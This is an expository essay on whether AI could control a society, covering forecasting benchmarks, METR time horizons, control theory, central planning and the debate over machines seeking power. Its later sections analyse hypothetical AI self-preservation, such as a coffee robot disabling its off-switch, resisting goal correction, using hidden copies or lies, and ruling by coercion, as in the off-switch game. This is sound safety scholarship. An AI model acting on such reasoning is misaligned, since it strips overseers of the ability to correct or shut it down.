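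AI systems have now roughly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on questions about future events. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system by the company Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions, which depend more on judgment about one-off events. The institute recalled that the commentator Nate Silver had expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one or two, which was much closer.

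"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test did not detect a difference, and this test had weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with an old human result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In March, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had also noted that the questions resolved by then were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

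Another problem with the market questions is that the forecasters see the market's price. Dominus (2026) examined the results of all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human and machine, as of 11 August. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, none had demonstrably beaten the price, and 442 had done worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warned that systems with access to human forecasts may match people by copying those forecasts.

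Metaculus, another forecasting platform, compares AI systems with professional forecasters in the same season, which avoids the frozen baseline. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points a question. Metaculus found that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the ten best, so adding more machines did not by itself improve the forecast.

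In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, an AI took first place on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that together had raised more than $15 million. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that entrants forecast only four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still do better over several years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

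Much of the improvement seems to come from processing more information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. The forecaster once thought that machines would fail because they lacked judgment, but he now suspects that people often use judgment because they don't have time for the full analysis.

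### Whether people are already near the limit

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They meant particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They argued that forecasts of such events have a large "irreducible error" and that people already come close to that limit. They admitted it was unclear how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means stating probabilities that do not match how often things happen.

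Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has matched people but not outperformed them. They did not claim that AI would stay behind trained forecasters, which would have fared much worse. Their reason may still be wrong, because a system that has just reached the human level may stop there or go on to pass it. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

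Elections alone will not settle the question soon. In August 2026, Kalshi gave a candidate in Wisconsin a 95 per cent chance, and the candidate lost. Its founders replied, as Fortune (2026) reports, that 5 per cent is not zero. They were right that a single upset proves little. How many elections would be enough follows from the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take contests that are truly even. A forecaster who is off by δ scores worse than one who always says 50 per cent by δ² on average, but from one contest to the next this difference varies by about δ. For the average to stand out by two standard errors, the number of independent contests has to be:

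n = 4/δ²

It takes 1,600 contests to detect an error of five percentage points. In Metaculus's spring comparison, professionals and bots answered the same 99 questions, which by this rough rule is enough to detect only errors of about 20 points or more. A machine could be usefully better than the best people for years before its record on elections proved it.

Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on box-office takings. The computer scientist Daniel Reeves, one of the study's co-authors, takes this as a sign that little more can be predicted. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep matches uncertain, for example with salary caps. Prediction markets' Brier scores were 0.04 better than a coin flip's on sports,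 while those of Metaculus's professional forecasters are 0.13 better on mostly geopolitical questions. On a scale where an average person scores 0, professionals 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, Alexander uses two rough analogies with past progress to estimate ceilings for AI of 56 and 65. He puts the odds that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 to 30. The analogies are so loose that these numbers mainly show how little anyone knows about the limit, though even the higher ceiling leaves 35 points of the scale out of reach.

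### How long a task an AI agent can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a different kind of horizon. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. By May 2026, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from about three to four months. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years.

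METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for anyone who wants to depend on the result. If a system is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, one with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

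Most of the tasks are in software, and a long programming task requires little foresight because the system can run the program, see that it fails and try again, and the program will behave the same way tomorrow. METR's results support Barak and Edelman's forecast about AI engineers. They provide little evidence about the AI chief executive, which would have to influence people and wait years for the outcome.

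### Why chess and mathematics differ from politics

Machines are furthest ahead of people in chess. The highest rating a human has reached is 2882, while the top programs are rated around 3600 on their own lists. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but with a gap of 700 points the human would score less than 2 per cent of the available points. Human players paired with programs used to beat programs alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such pairs since AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, probably because the human partner no longer adds anything.

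In chess, the whole board is visible and the rules never change. A program can play millions of games against itself, return to any position to try another move, and learn at the end of each game who won. Mathematics offers much the same conditions. A checker can confirm a proof in far less time than it takes to find one, and AI systems have begun to solve important open problems. Narayanan and Kapoor add that chess, unlike most human affairs, rewards fast calculation in long sequences.

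In politics, much of the relevant information is in other people's heads, and those people change their plans when they learn of a forecast. History also runs only once, but developers of AI forecasters partly get around this. They give a system only the information available before some past event, have it predict the outcome, then wipe its memory and run it again with different instructions. The system can practise on the same election as often as they like, which no human forecaster can do.

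But such practice teaches a system to predict what happened, and a ruler needs to know what would happen if he did something else. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts thought in November that they still trailed the top superforecasters. Even a correct answer can mislead a ruler if he mistakes a sign for a cause. If voters tend to turn to the opposition when a recession is already on its way, an opposition victory is a sign that a recession is more likely, but doesn't cause one. To find out what a policy causes, a planner usually has to try it on real people and wait for the result, and a faster computer does not shorten the wait.

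## What controlling a society requires besides computation

A forecaster who knows exactly where a hurricane will land cannot turn it away. Controlling something requires sensing its state, choosing a response and being able to carry out that response. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches a boiler on or off, and the boiler heats the house. If the boiler breaks, a better thermometer won't warm the house. The thermostat also has no goal of its own, and the people in the house set the target temperature.

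Computation helps mainly with choosing what to do, and to some extent with interpreting sensor data. Two results from control theory show how much depends on the other parts of control.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, published his law of requisite variety in 1956. It concerns systems in which no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. In such a system:

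number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose a ministry faces 1,000 kinds of disruption and has 10 standard orders, and that different disruptions met with the same order end in different outcomes. The ministry must use at least one order for 100 or more disruptions, so there will be at least 100 different outcomes. A faster computer may find the best way to match orders to disruptions sooner, but it can't reduce the number of outcomes below 100. To get the same outcome every time, the ministry would need 1,000 different orders.

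With variety measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives this form, with one further term:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes. K is the variety that passive buffers absorb, as a grain stockpile absorbs small differences between harvests. In the ministry's case, 9.97 − 3.32 leaves 6.64 bits, which is again 100 outcomes. A buffer that absorbed one bit would cut the number of outcomes to 50 before anyone made a decision.

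The law of requisite variety applies when different problems need different responses, as most diseases do. Often, though, one response handles several problems. A roof keeps the floor dry in rain, snow and hail. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

A large stock of remedies is also useless to someone who can't tell which one to use. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* points out that a blind choice is less likely to be right the more kinds of disturbance there are. A ministry that picked at random from 1,000 orders, each right for a different disruption, would succeed one time in a thousand. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby (1958) related his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information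 theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

### What a bit of information is worth

The link between information and control became more exact with Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Seth Lloyd, whose forecast about human artifacts followed a year later, and Hugo Touchette measured uncertainty by entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. A fair coin that has landed out of sight has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that everyone can see has none. Touchette and Lloyd proved that a controller can reduce a system's entropy by at most:

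ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(without feedback) + I(X;C)

The first term on the right is the largest reduction the controller could achieve without observing the system. The mutual information, I(X;C), is the number of bits the controller learns by observing the system. Each bit learned can therefore add at most one bit to the reduction.

In their example, a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. The controller can't make either position more likely without checking the switch first. If it checks, it gains one bit of information, and by flipping the switch whenever it is at 1, it can ensure that the switch always ends at 0. This reduces the uncertainty by one bit, the most the bound allows.

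A controller that looks at a two-position switch learns one bit, but cannot use it if the switch is jammed. Information limits how much control is possible, but does not provide the means to exercise that control. It also does not determine the goal, because always setting the switch to 0 reduces uncertainty as much as always setting it to 1, even if 0 cuts off a hospital's electricity. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control, and add that control requires more.

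The bound doesn't depend on computing speed. A computer can combine millions of reports that no person would have time to read, but no calculation on a report can extract more information about a factory than the report contains, which is a standard theorem of information theory.

The bound covers only a single step of control. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the version for many steps as very weak, because a controller can also use what it observed earlier. The bound therefore clarifies what one decision requires, but gives no firm limit on what a government could achieve in ten years.

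### Could a computer run an economy?

Economists have argued since the 1920s over whether a central authority could direct a whole economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) held that no single mind ever has all the relevant facts, though he granted that if one did, the rest would be a problem of logic. The facts are scattered among people such as the shipper who knows which tramp steamers will sail half empty, or the foreman who knows of an idle machine. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the figures may arrive too late to use.

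Hayek thought prices solve much of this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Each manufacturer needs to know only a few prices, whereas a planner would need to know about the mine, the manufacturers and all the substitutes for tin.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In 1967, he wrote that his task would now be much simpler. He would solve the equations for those prices on a computer "in less than a second" and ask his critics, "so what's the trouble?" Lange regarded the market as a computing device from before the age of electronics. A market takes a long time to settle and may never do so, and people gain and lose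 money while prices adjust.

This answers the claim that nobody could solve so many equations in practice, which Lange attributed to Hayek and the economist Lionel Robbins. It does not answer Hayek's 1945 article, which is about where the numbers in the equations come from. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) relays a researcher's complaint, from a 1973 book on Soviet planning, that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent on modelling. Lange also conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that the market would still have to confirm computed forecasts of consumer demand.

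How hard the equations are is a separate question, which Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, tried to settle with a calculation. He considered linear programming, a method that finds the best plan when inputs and outputs rise in proportion. For n variables, m constraints and a tolerated error ε, the best guarantee he knew of was a number of steps proportional to:

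(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the constraints grow in step with the variables, the solving time grows as n^3.5, so a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. A plan also has to distinguish a coat in Smolensk from one in Moscow, and with a thousand locations, 12 million variables become 12 billion. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve the smaller problem in one second. The larger one would then take about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan barely helps, because raising the allowed error from one in a million to one in a thousand only halves the time.

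The estimate of a thousand years was for 2012 computers. Shalizi wrote that desktop machines, which then performed very roughly 10^11 operations per second, took a few minutes to handle 12 million variables. A data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 10^20, a billion times as many. If the chips could share the work perfectly, they would finish the plan for a thousand locations in about two hours. They can't, but even at a thousandth of that efficiency they would finish in two or three months. But a plan for a million locations would take millions of years even if the chips shared the work perfectly. Computation is therefore no longer a convincing reason why a coarse plan must fail, though it still rules out a very fine one. Better methods may shorten all these times.

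Shalizi's other objections have held up better. Many costs do not rise in proportion to output. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much empty as full, and no general method solves large problems of that kind quickly. The planner also has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and make similar comparisons for millions of other goods. A firm can use profit to guide its decisions, but a whole economy cannot, because profit is a claim on goods that somebody else produces. If citizens vote on a summary of the plan, officials still have to settle the details, which also involve value judgments. A dictator would not solve this, because one person has no real preferences about most of the 12 million products, and more computing power would not supply them.

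### Whether AI changes the answer

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the strongest recent case against Hayek. It argues that AI turns local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, and lets headquarters process far more of that data at once. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers insisted on peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from checkout data.

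Their model compares a firm in which headquarters owns all the assets with one in which local managers own them. Let N be the number of local units and K the number that headquarters can keep track of. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that value, without the multiplier, that the manager could realise alone. Central ownership is certain to be better if:

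λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In an example with 100 units and an α of 0.2, suppose headquarters can follow only 10 of the units. Coordination then has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to guarantee, under the formula, that centralising is worthwhile. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, an increase of about 20 per cent in the value of effort is enough.

Some firms moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that such trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also expect some decisions to stay local, for example where a case is too rare to have left much data or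 a signal from the centre would arrive too late.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the knowledge can flow the other way. An independent café owner with a good AI system might no longer need a chain's headquarters for its knowledge of marketing and supply chains. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of firms. That doubt seems justified. Walmart knows what its customers buy because they are free to buy elsewhere, and it plans using prices that it did not have to invent. Its success shows that an organisation can plan on a very large scale inside a market, but it doesn't show that one could do so without a market.

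### Chile's Cybersyn

Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile tried to manage part of the economy by computer between 1971 and 1973. Project Cybersyn, designed by the British cybernetician Stafford Beer, linked state-run enterprises by telex to a single mainframe in Santiago. Factories reported figures such as raw material stocks and worker absences. Software alerted a factory when its figures fell outside the normal range, and notified the central government if the deviation was serious. The project also included an economic simulator and an operations room where officials were to make quick decisions.

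Cybersyn's sensing was therefore fairly good for its time, though limited to a small set of indicators from state enterprises. Its power to act was much weaker. It could warn that a factory was short of steel but could not supply any, and the government could give orders to its own managers but not to private shopkeepers or foreign lenders. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the telex network helped officials direct the trucks they still had and get supplies through, but it gave them no way to make the strikers drive.

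Cybersyn ended with General Augusto Pinochet's coup in September 1973. Mises Wire's *Allende’s Central Planning Machine* attributes Allende's fall to the coup, even though the site opposes central planning. The project was unfinished and had run too briefly to show whether such planning could work. But its end shows that power lay with the army, which didn't need data on factories, such as how many workers were absent, to overthrow the government.

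### People react to being steered

Governing people differs from controlling a room's temperature with a thermostat because people try to guess what the government will do next. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Suppose that spending has always risen along with a certain kind of bank deposit, and the central bank limits those deposits to restrain spending. Banks then offer their customers another kind of account, so spending rises even though the deposits stay within the limit.

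The American economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why even an accurate model of the past can mislead a government. In a simple version of his argument, unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

As long as people expect 2 per cent inflation, a year of 4 per cent inflation brings unemployment down from 5 to 4 per cent. A government that sees this pattern may decide to hold inflation at 4 per cent for good. People then come to expect 4 per cent, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent while inflation stays at 4. A computer with more data from the earlier years would have estimated the old pattern more precisely and made the government more confident in its mistake. A better model would include expectations, as central banks' models now do, but the old data contain the least information about how people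 react to new policies.

People also change what they tell the government. Shalizi notes that factory managers lie to planners about their resources and capacities, and that mathematics offers no good way of dealing with this. Information theory can at least measure the loss. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, and 11 per cent of the answers given are false but the planner can't tell which, each answer carries half a bit instead of one. The most control that the planner can gain by asking is therefore also halved. Cameras and meters can replace some of the reports, although people learn to falsify what these record too.

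A machine that made everyone's decisions well might have less and less new human experience to learn from, even without any deceit. In *AI Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model people who add a little to the whole community's knowledge when they work to solve their own problems. In the model, AI advice that fits each person's case replaces that work, so the community loses the knowledge it would have added. The model is theoretical, and nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

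### Ruling without fine control

All this counts against a machine that tries to run a society in detail, which rulers have seldom done. The Soviet Communist Party planned the economy badly by most accounts and still ruled for about seventy years. A ruler who only wants to stay in power can ignore most of the 12 million products and concentrate on a few things, such as the army, the police and the supply of food and money.

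If a ruler distinguishes only between staying in power and losing it, one response may work against hundreds of disturbances, and then the condition of Ashby's law no longer holds. In Touchette and Lloyd's example, the controller needs information because it can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If it could force the switch to 0 from either position, it would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without knowing the switch's position. A curfew works similarly, because the police can clear the streets without knowing where anybody meant to go.

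Networks can provide such points of coercion. If 100 units all deal directly with one another, each has 99 links, and breaking one link isolates no one. If all dealings pass through a hub, whoever runs the hub can cut off any unit by breaking one link. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that this gives headquarters an advantage in enforcing contracts, since it can withhold access to the whole network, while a local manager can withhold only his own assets. Whoever controlled a country's only payment system could similarly cut off any citizen, without having to understand the economy.

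A computer that imposed a curfew would need people who obeyed its orders to enforce it, or machines that could replace them. How much force can achieve also depends on what the ruler wants from the ruled. A strict curfew would keep workers away from chip factories and power stations, so a machine that needed people to run those would face many of the planner's problems again. If it only needed people to stay out of its way, it could rule with far less information than a machine that depended on their work.

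## Whether a capable machine would want power

A machine able to impose a curfew on a whole country would still need a reason to do so. It might have a drive to dominate, or it might have a different goal that power would help it achieve. Those who think machines will not want power mostly argue that machines would lack a drive to dominate, while those who fear the opposite mostly argue that power would be useful for other goals.

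### Intelligence without a wish to rule

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it comes from natural selection, which favoured those that survived and reproduced. Among the primates from which people descend, intelligence helped individuals to dominate others, so people tend to associate the two. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that they have no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

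LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. Males of both species fight over mates, which LeCun and Zador take as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Two species are a small sample, but one intelligent animal with no wish to dominate is enough to show that intelligence does not require that wish.

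Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) makes the same distinction: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human reasoning is combined with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competition. Pinker thinks people who fear power-hungry machines have mistaken a circuit in the human brain for the nature of intelligence. His argument gives a biological basis for Samuel's older claim that a machine has no will of its own.

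### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is far more worried about AI than Pinker is, but he separates intelligence from goals just as sharply. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other.

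Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine could use all that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, he argues, a machine might plan superbly without being able to grasp them.

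Both sides of the dispute can use the thesis that intelligence and goals are separate. Pinker uses it to argue that a brilliant machine need not want to dominate, and Bostrom to argue that such a machine need not be kind or respect human life. The thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, raises the worry that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want. Bostrom mentions that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model trained on human writing is a much looser copy, but it might still pick up some of the ambition in that writing, even though it did not evolve by natural selection.

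Pinker also rejects the fear that a machine would follow a badly worded order literally, for example by flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He thinks such stories are self-refuting, because the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to see what people meant. This is a good argument against misunderstanding as the cause of a disaster, but a weaker one against indifference. A machine might understand exactly what people meant and still pursue something else, just as cigarette company executives sell cigarettes while understanding that their customers would rather not get cancer.

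### Power as a means to other goals

In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly all advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as survival and resources, because these would help them achieve almost any final goal.

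An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving. It therefore has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom dislikes calling this a "drive" because the word suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with other things they want, but few would say that people have a drive to file.

Bostrom's list also includes better technology, greater intelligence and the preservation of the agent's own goals. The last matters most for human control. An agent that wants to make paper clips can expect fewer paper clips if somebody changes its goal to making staples, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom allows exceptions here too. An agent might, for example, adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*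 argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals, while Gallow finds that rationality does favour preserving them.

All this applies most clearly to an agent that consistently does whatever best serves its goal. Grace points out that no physical system can do this perfectly, because the calculations are too hard, and that many useful systems need not come close. She imagines a series of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, a better one also opens the windows, and the most extreme builds a mining empire to pay for keeping the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Buyers would presumably want one much less extreme than the last. Similarly, an AI could try to make a supermarket chain profitable as a person would, and be very good at it, without taking every opportunity to increase profit.

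### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, condensed the argument into an example during a public Facebook exchange with LeCun in 2019. A reader later reproduced the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In the example, a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. A person nearby may switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell observed that the best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot any hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

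A milder version, in which the robot only disables its own off-switch, shows what the result depends on. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, let p be the probability that someone switches it off on the way, and let c be the cost of disabling the switch. The robot can then expect:

leaving the switch alone: 1 − p

disabling the switch: 1 − c

The robot does better by disabling its off switch whenever c, the share of the coffee's value it loses by doing so, is less than p, the chance that it would otherwise be switched off. If p is 1 per cent, c is 0.2 per cent and the coffee is worth 1, the robot can expect 0.998 if it disables the switch and 0.99 if it leaves it alone. The calculation doesn't involve evolution or testosterone, so LeCun and Zador's argument about primates doesn't affect it.

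LeCun's main answer was that engineers would put safeguards into the robot's objective. Suppose they subtract a penalty h whenever the robot does harm, and that disabling the switch counts as harm. Disabling it then pays only if:

c + h < p

Since p cannot exceed 1, a penalty of 1 or more always stops the robot. LeCun compared a robot without a penalty term to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one, and he is right about this robot and this harm.

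But the penalty only covers harms the designer has described. Zador objected to Russell that killing people is an unnatural way to protect a coffee run, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off-switch. The force field injures nobody, so if the penalty is for injuring people, h is 0 and the robot puts up the field whenever c is less than p. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. The designer can add a penalty for force fields, but also has to think of locked doors, hidden copies and lies. Suppose there are 100 ways around the switch and the designer has an independent 99 per cent chance of covering each. The chance of covering them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

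A penalty may also be too small for the job. If the task is worth V instead of 1, the robot gains by disabling the switch when c + h is less than pV. A penalty of 1 is enough for the coffee robot, but if the task is worth 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 10. An extremely high penalty can stop the robot from doing the task at all. If every trip with hot coffee carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of scalding someone and the penalty for that is 20,000, the expected penalty is 2. That is twice what the coffee is worth, so the robot never makes the trip.

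### LeCun's five replies

The safeguard was the second of LeCun's five replies to Russell in the debate. The first was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can switch it off then. That is true, because the robot would still lose c by disabling the switch and would no longer gain anything. Grace makes a similar point about short-term goals: someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing should not spend the time acquiring resources. But the coffee robot can disable its switch before it sets out, and some goals never end. Another participant gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

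When LeCun said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, Russell answered that companies give machines the wrong objective all the time, as when social media systems maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook would have had no reason to stop if the objective had been right. The case supports both of them, because competent engineers gave a poor objective to a system that reached billions of people, but they later noticed the problem and changed the objective, and the system did nothing to prevent them.

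LeCun's third reply was that engineers could add new terms to the objective later, much as education and laws shape human behaviour. He expected this to be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can alter a machine's objective directly. But as Bostrom described, a capable machine with the wrong goal has a reason to prevent the correction. Giving the robot a new goal would stop it from fetching the coffee, just as switching it off would. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, said it was hard to rule out that future systems might foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set those objectives. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to judge the output of another. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a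 fixed judge does not work.

The fourth reply was that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. Zador added that people would retaliate against a robot that killed. Both threats increase c, the loss the machine would suffer by resisting, so they give a weak machine a good reason to leave the switch alone. They don't change its goal, and the deterrent weakens as the machine gets stronger.

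LeCun's last argument was that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Nobody in the debate gave evidence for that rule. Zador had also proposed "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, and Russell called the idea terrifying. Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would have weapons and might also have the wrong goals. LeCun thought of them as police with jurisdiction only over AI systems, but somebody would still have to give them the right objective.

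Bengio suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem of wrong goals, but Russell would not be. If failure meant the death of everyone alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would mean 8.2 million expected deaths, which makes Russell's attitude easy to understand. But the 99.9 per cent was only Bengio's illustration, and nobody in the debate showed how to estimate the real figure.

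LeCun maintained that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it and many people regard it as such a threat or close to one. He said that fossil-fuel companies maximise a fixed objective, profit, and had outwitted the rest of humanity. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim about design, but it is less useful as evidence about machines, because the companies are run by people, who have the motives that LeCun and Zador say a machine would lack.

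### A robot that is unsure of its goal

Russell's solution was to stop building machines that treat their objective as fixed and known. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, showed how this could give a robot a reason to leave its off-switch alone. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

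Let U be the value of the plan to the person, with 0 for switching off. A rational person allows the plan only if U is positive. The robot can therefore expect:

acting at once: E[U]

switching itself off: 0

letting the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

E stands for the expected value, the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Suppose the robot believes its plan is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If it acts at once, it expects 7 − 6 = 1. If it lets the person decide, it expects 7, because the person will stop the plan in the bad case. The person's decision gives the robot information about its own goal, so it does better by waiting.

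The coffee robot reasons differently because it treats the person as an obstacle. It assumes that the person will switch it off with probability p, whether its plan is good or bad. Leaving the choice to chance is never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore need to assume that the robot is uncertain and that the person chooses reasonably well.

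People make mistakes, so suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e, which is better than acting at once if e is below 46 per cent. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, waiting is better only if e is below about 2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch.

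Later work made the model more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, assumed that people reason imperfectly and concluded that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

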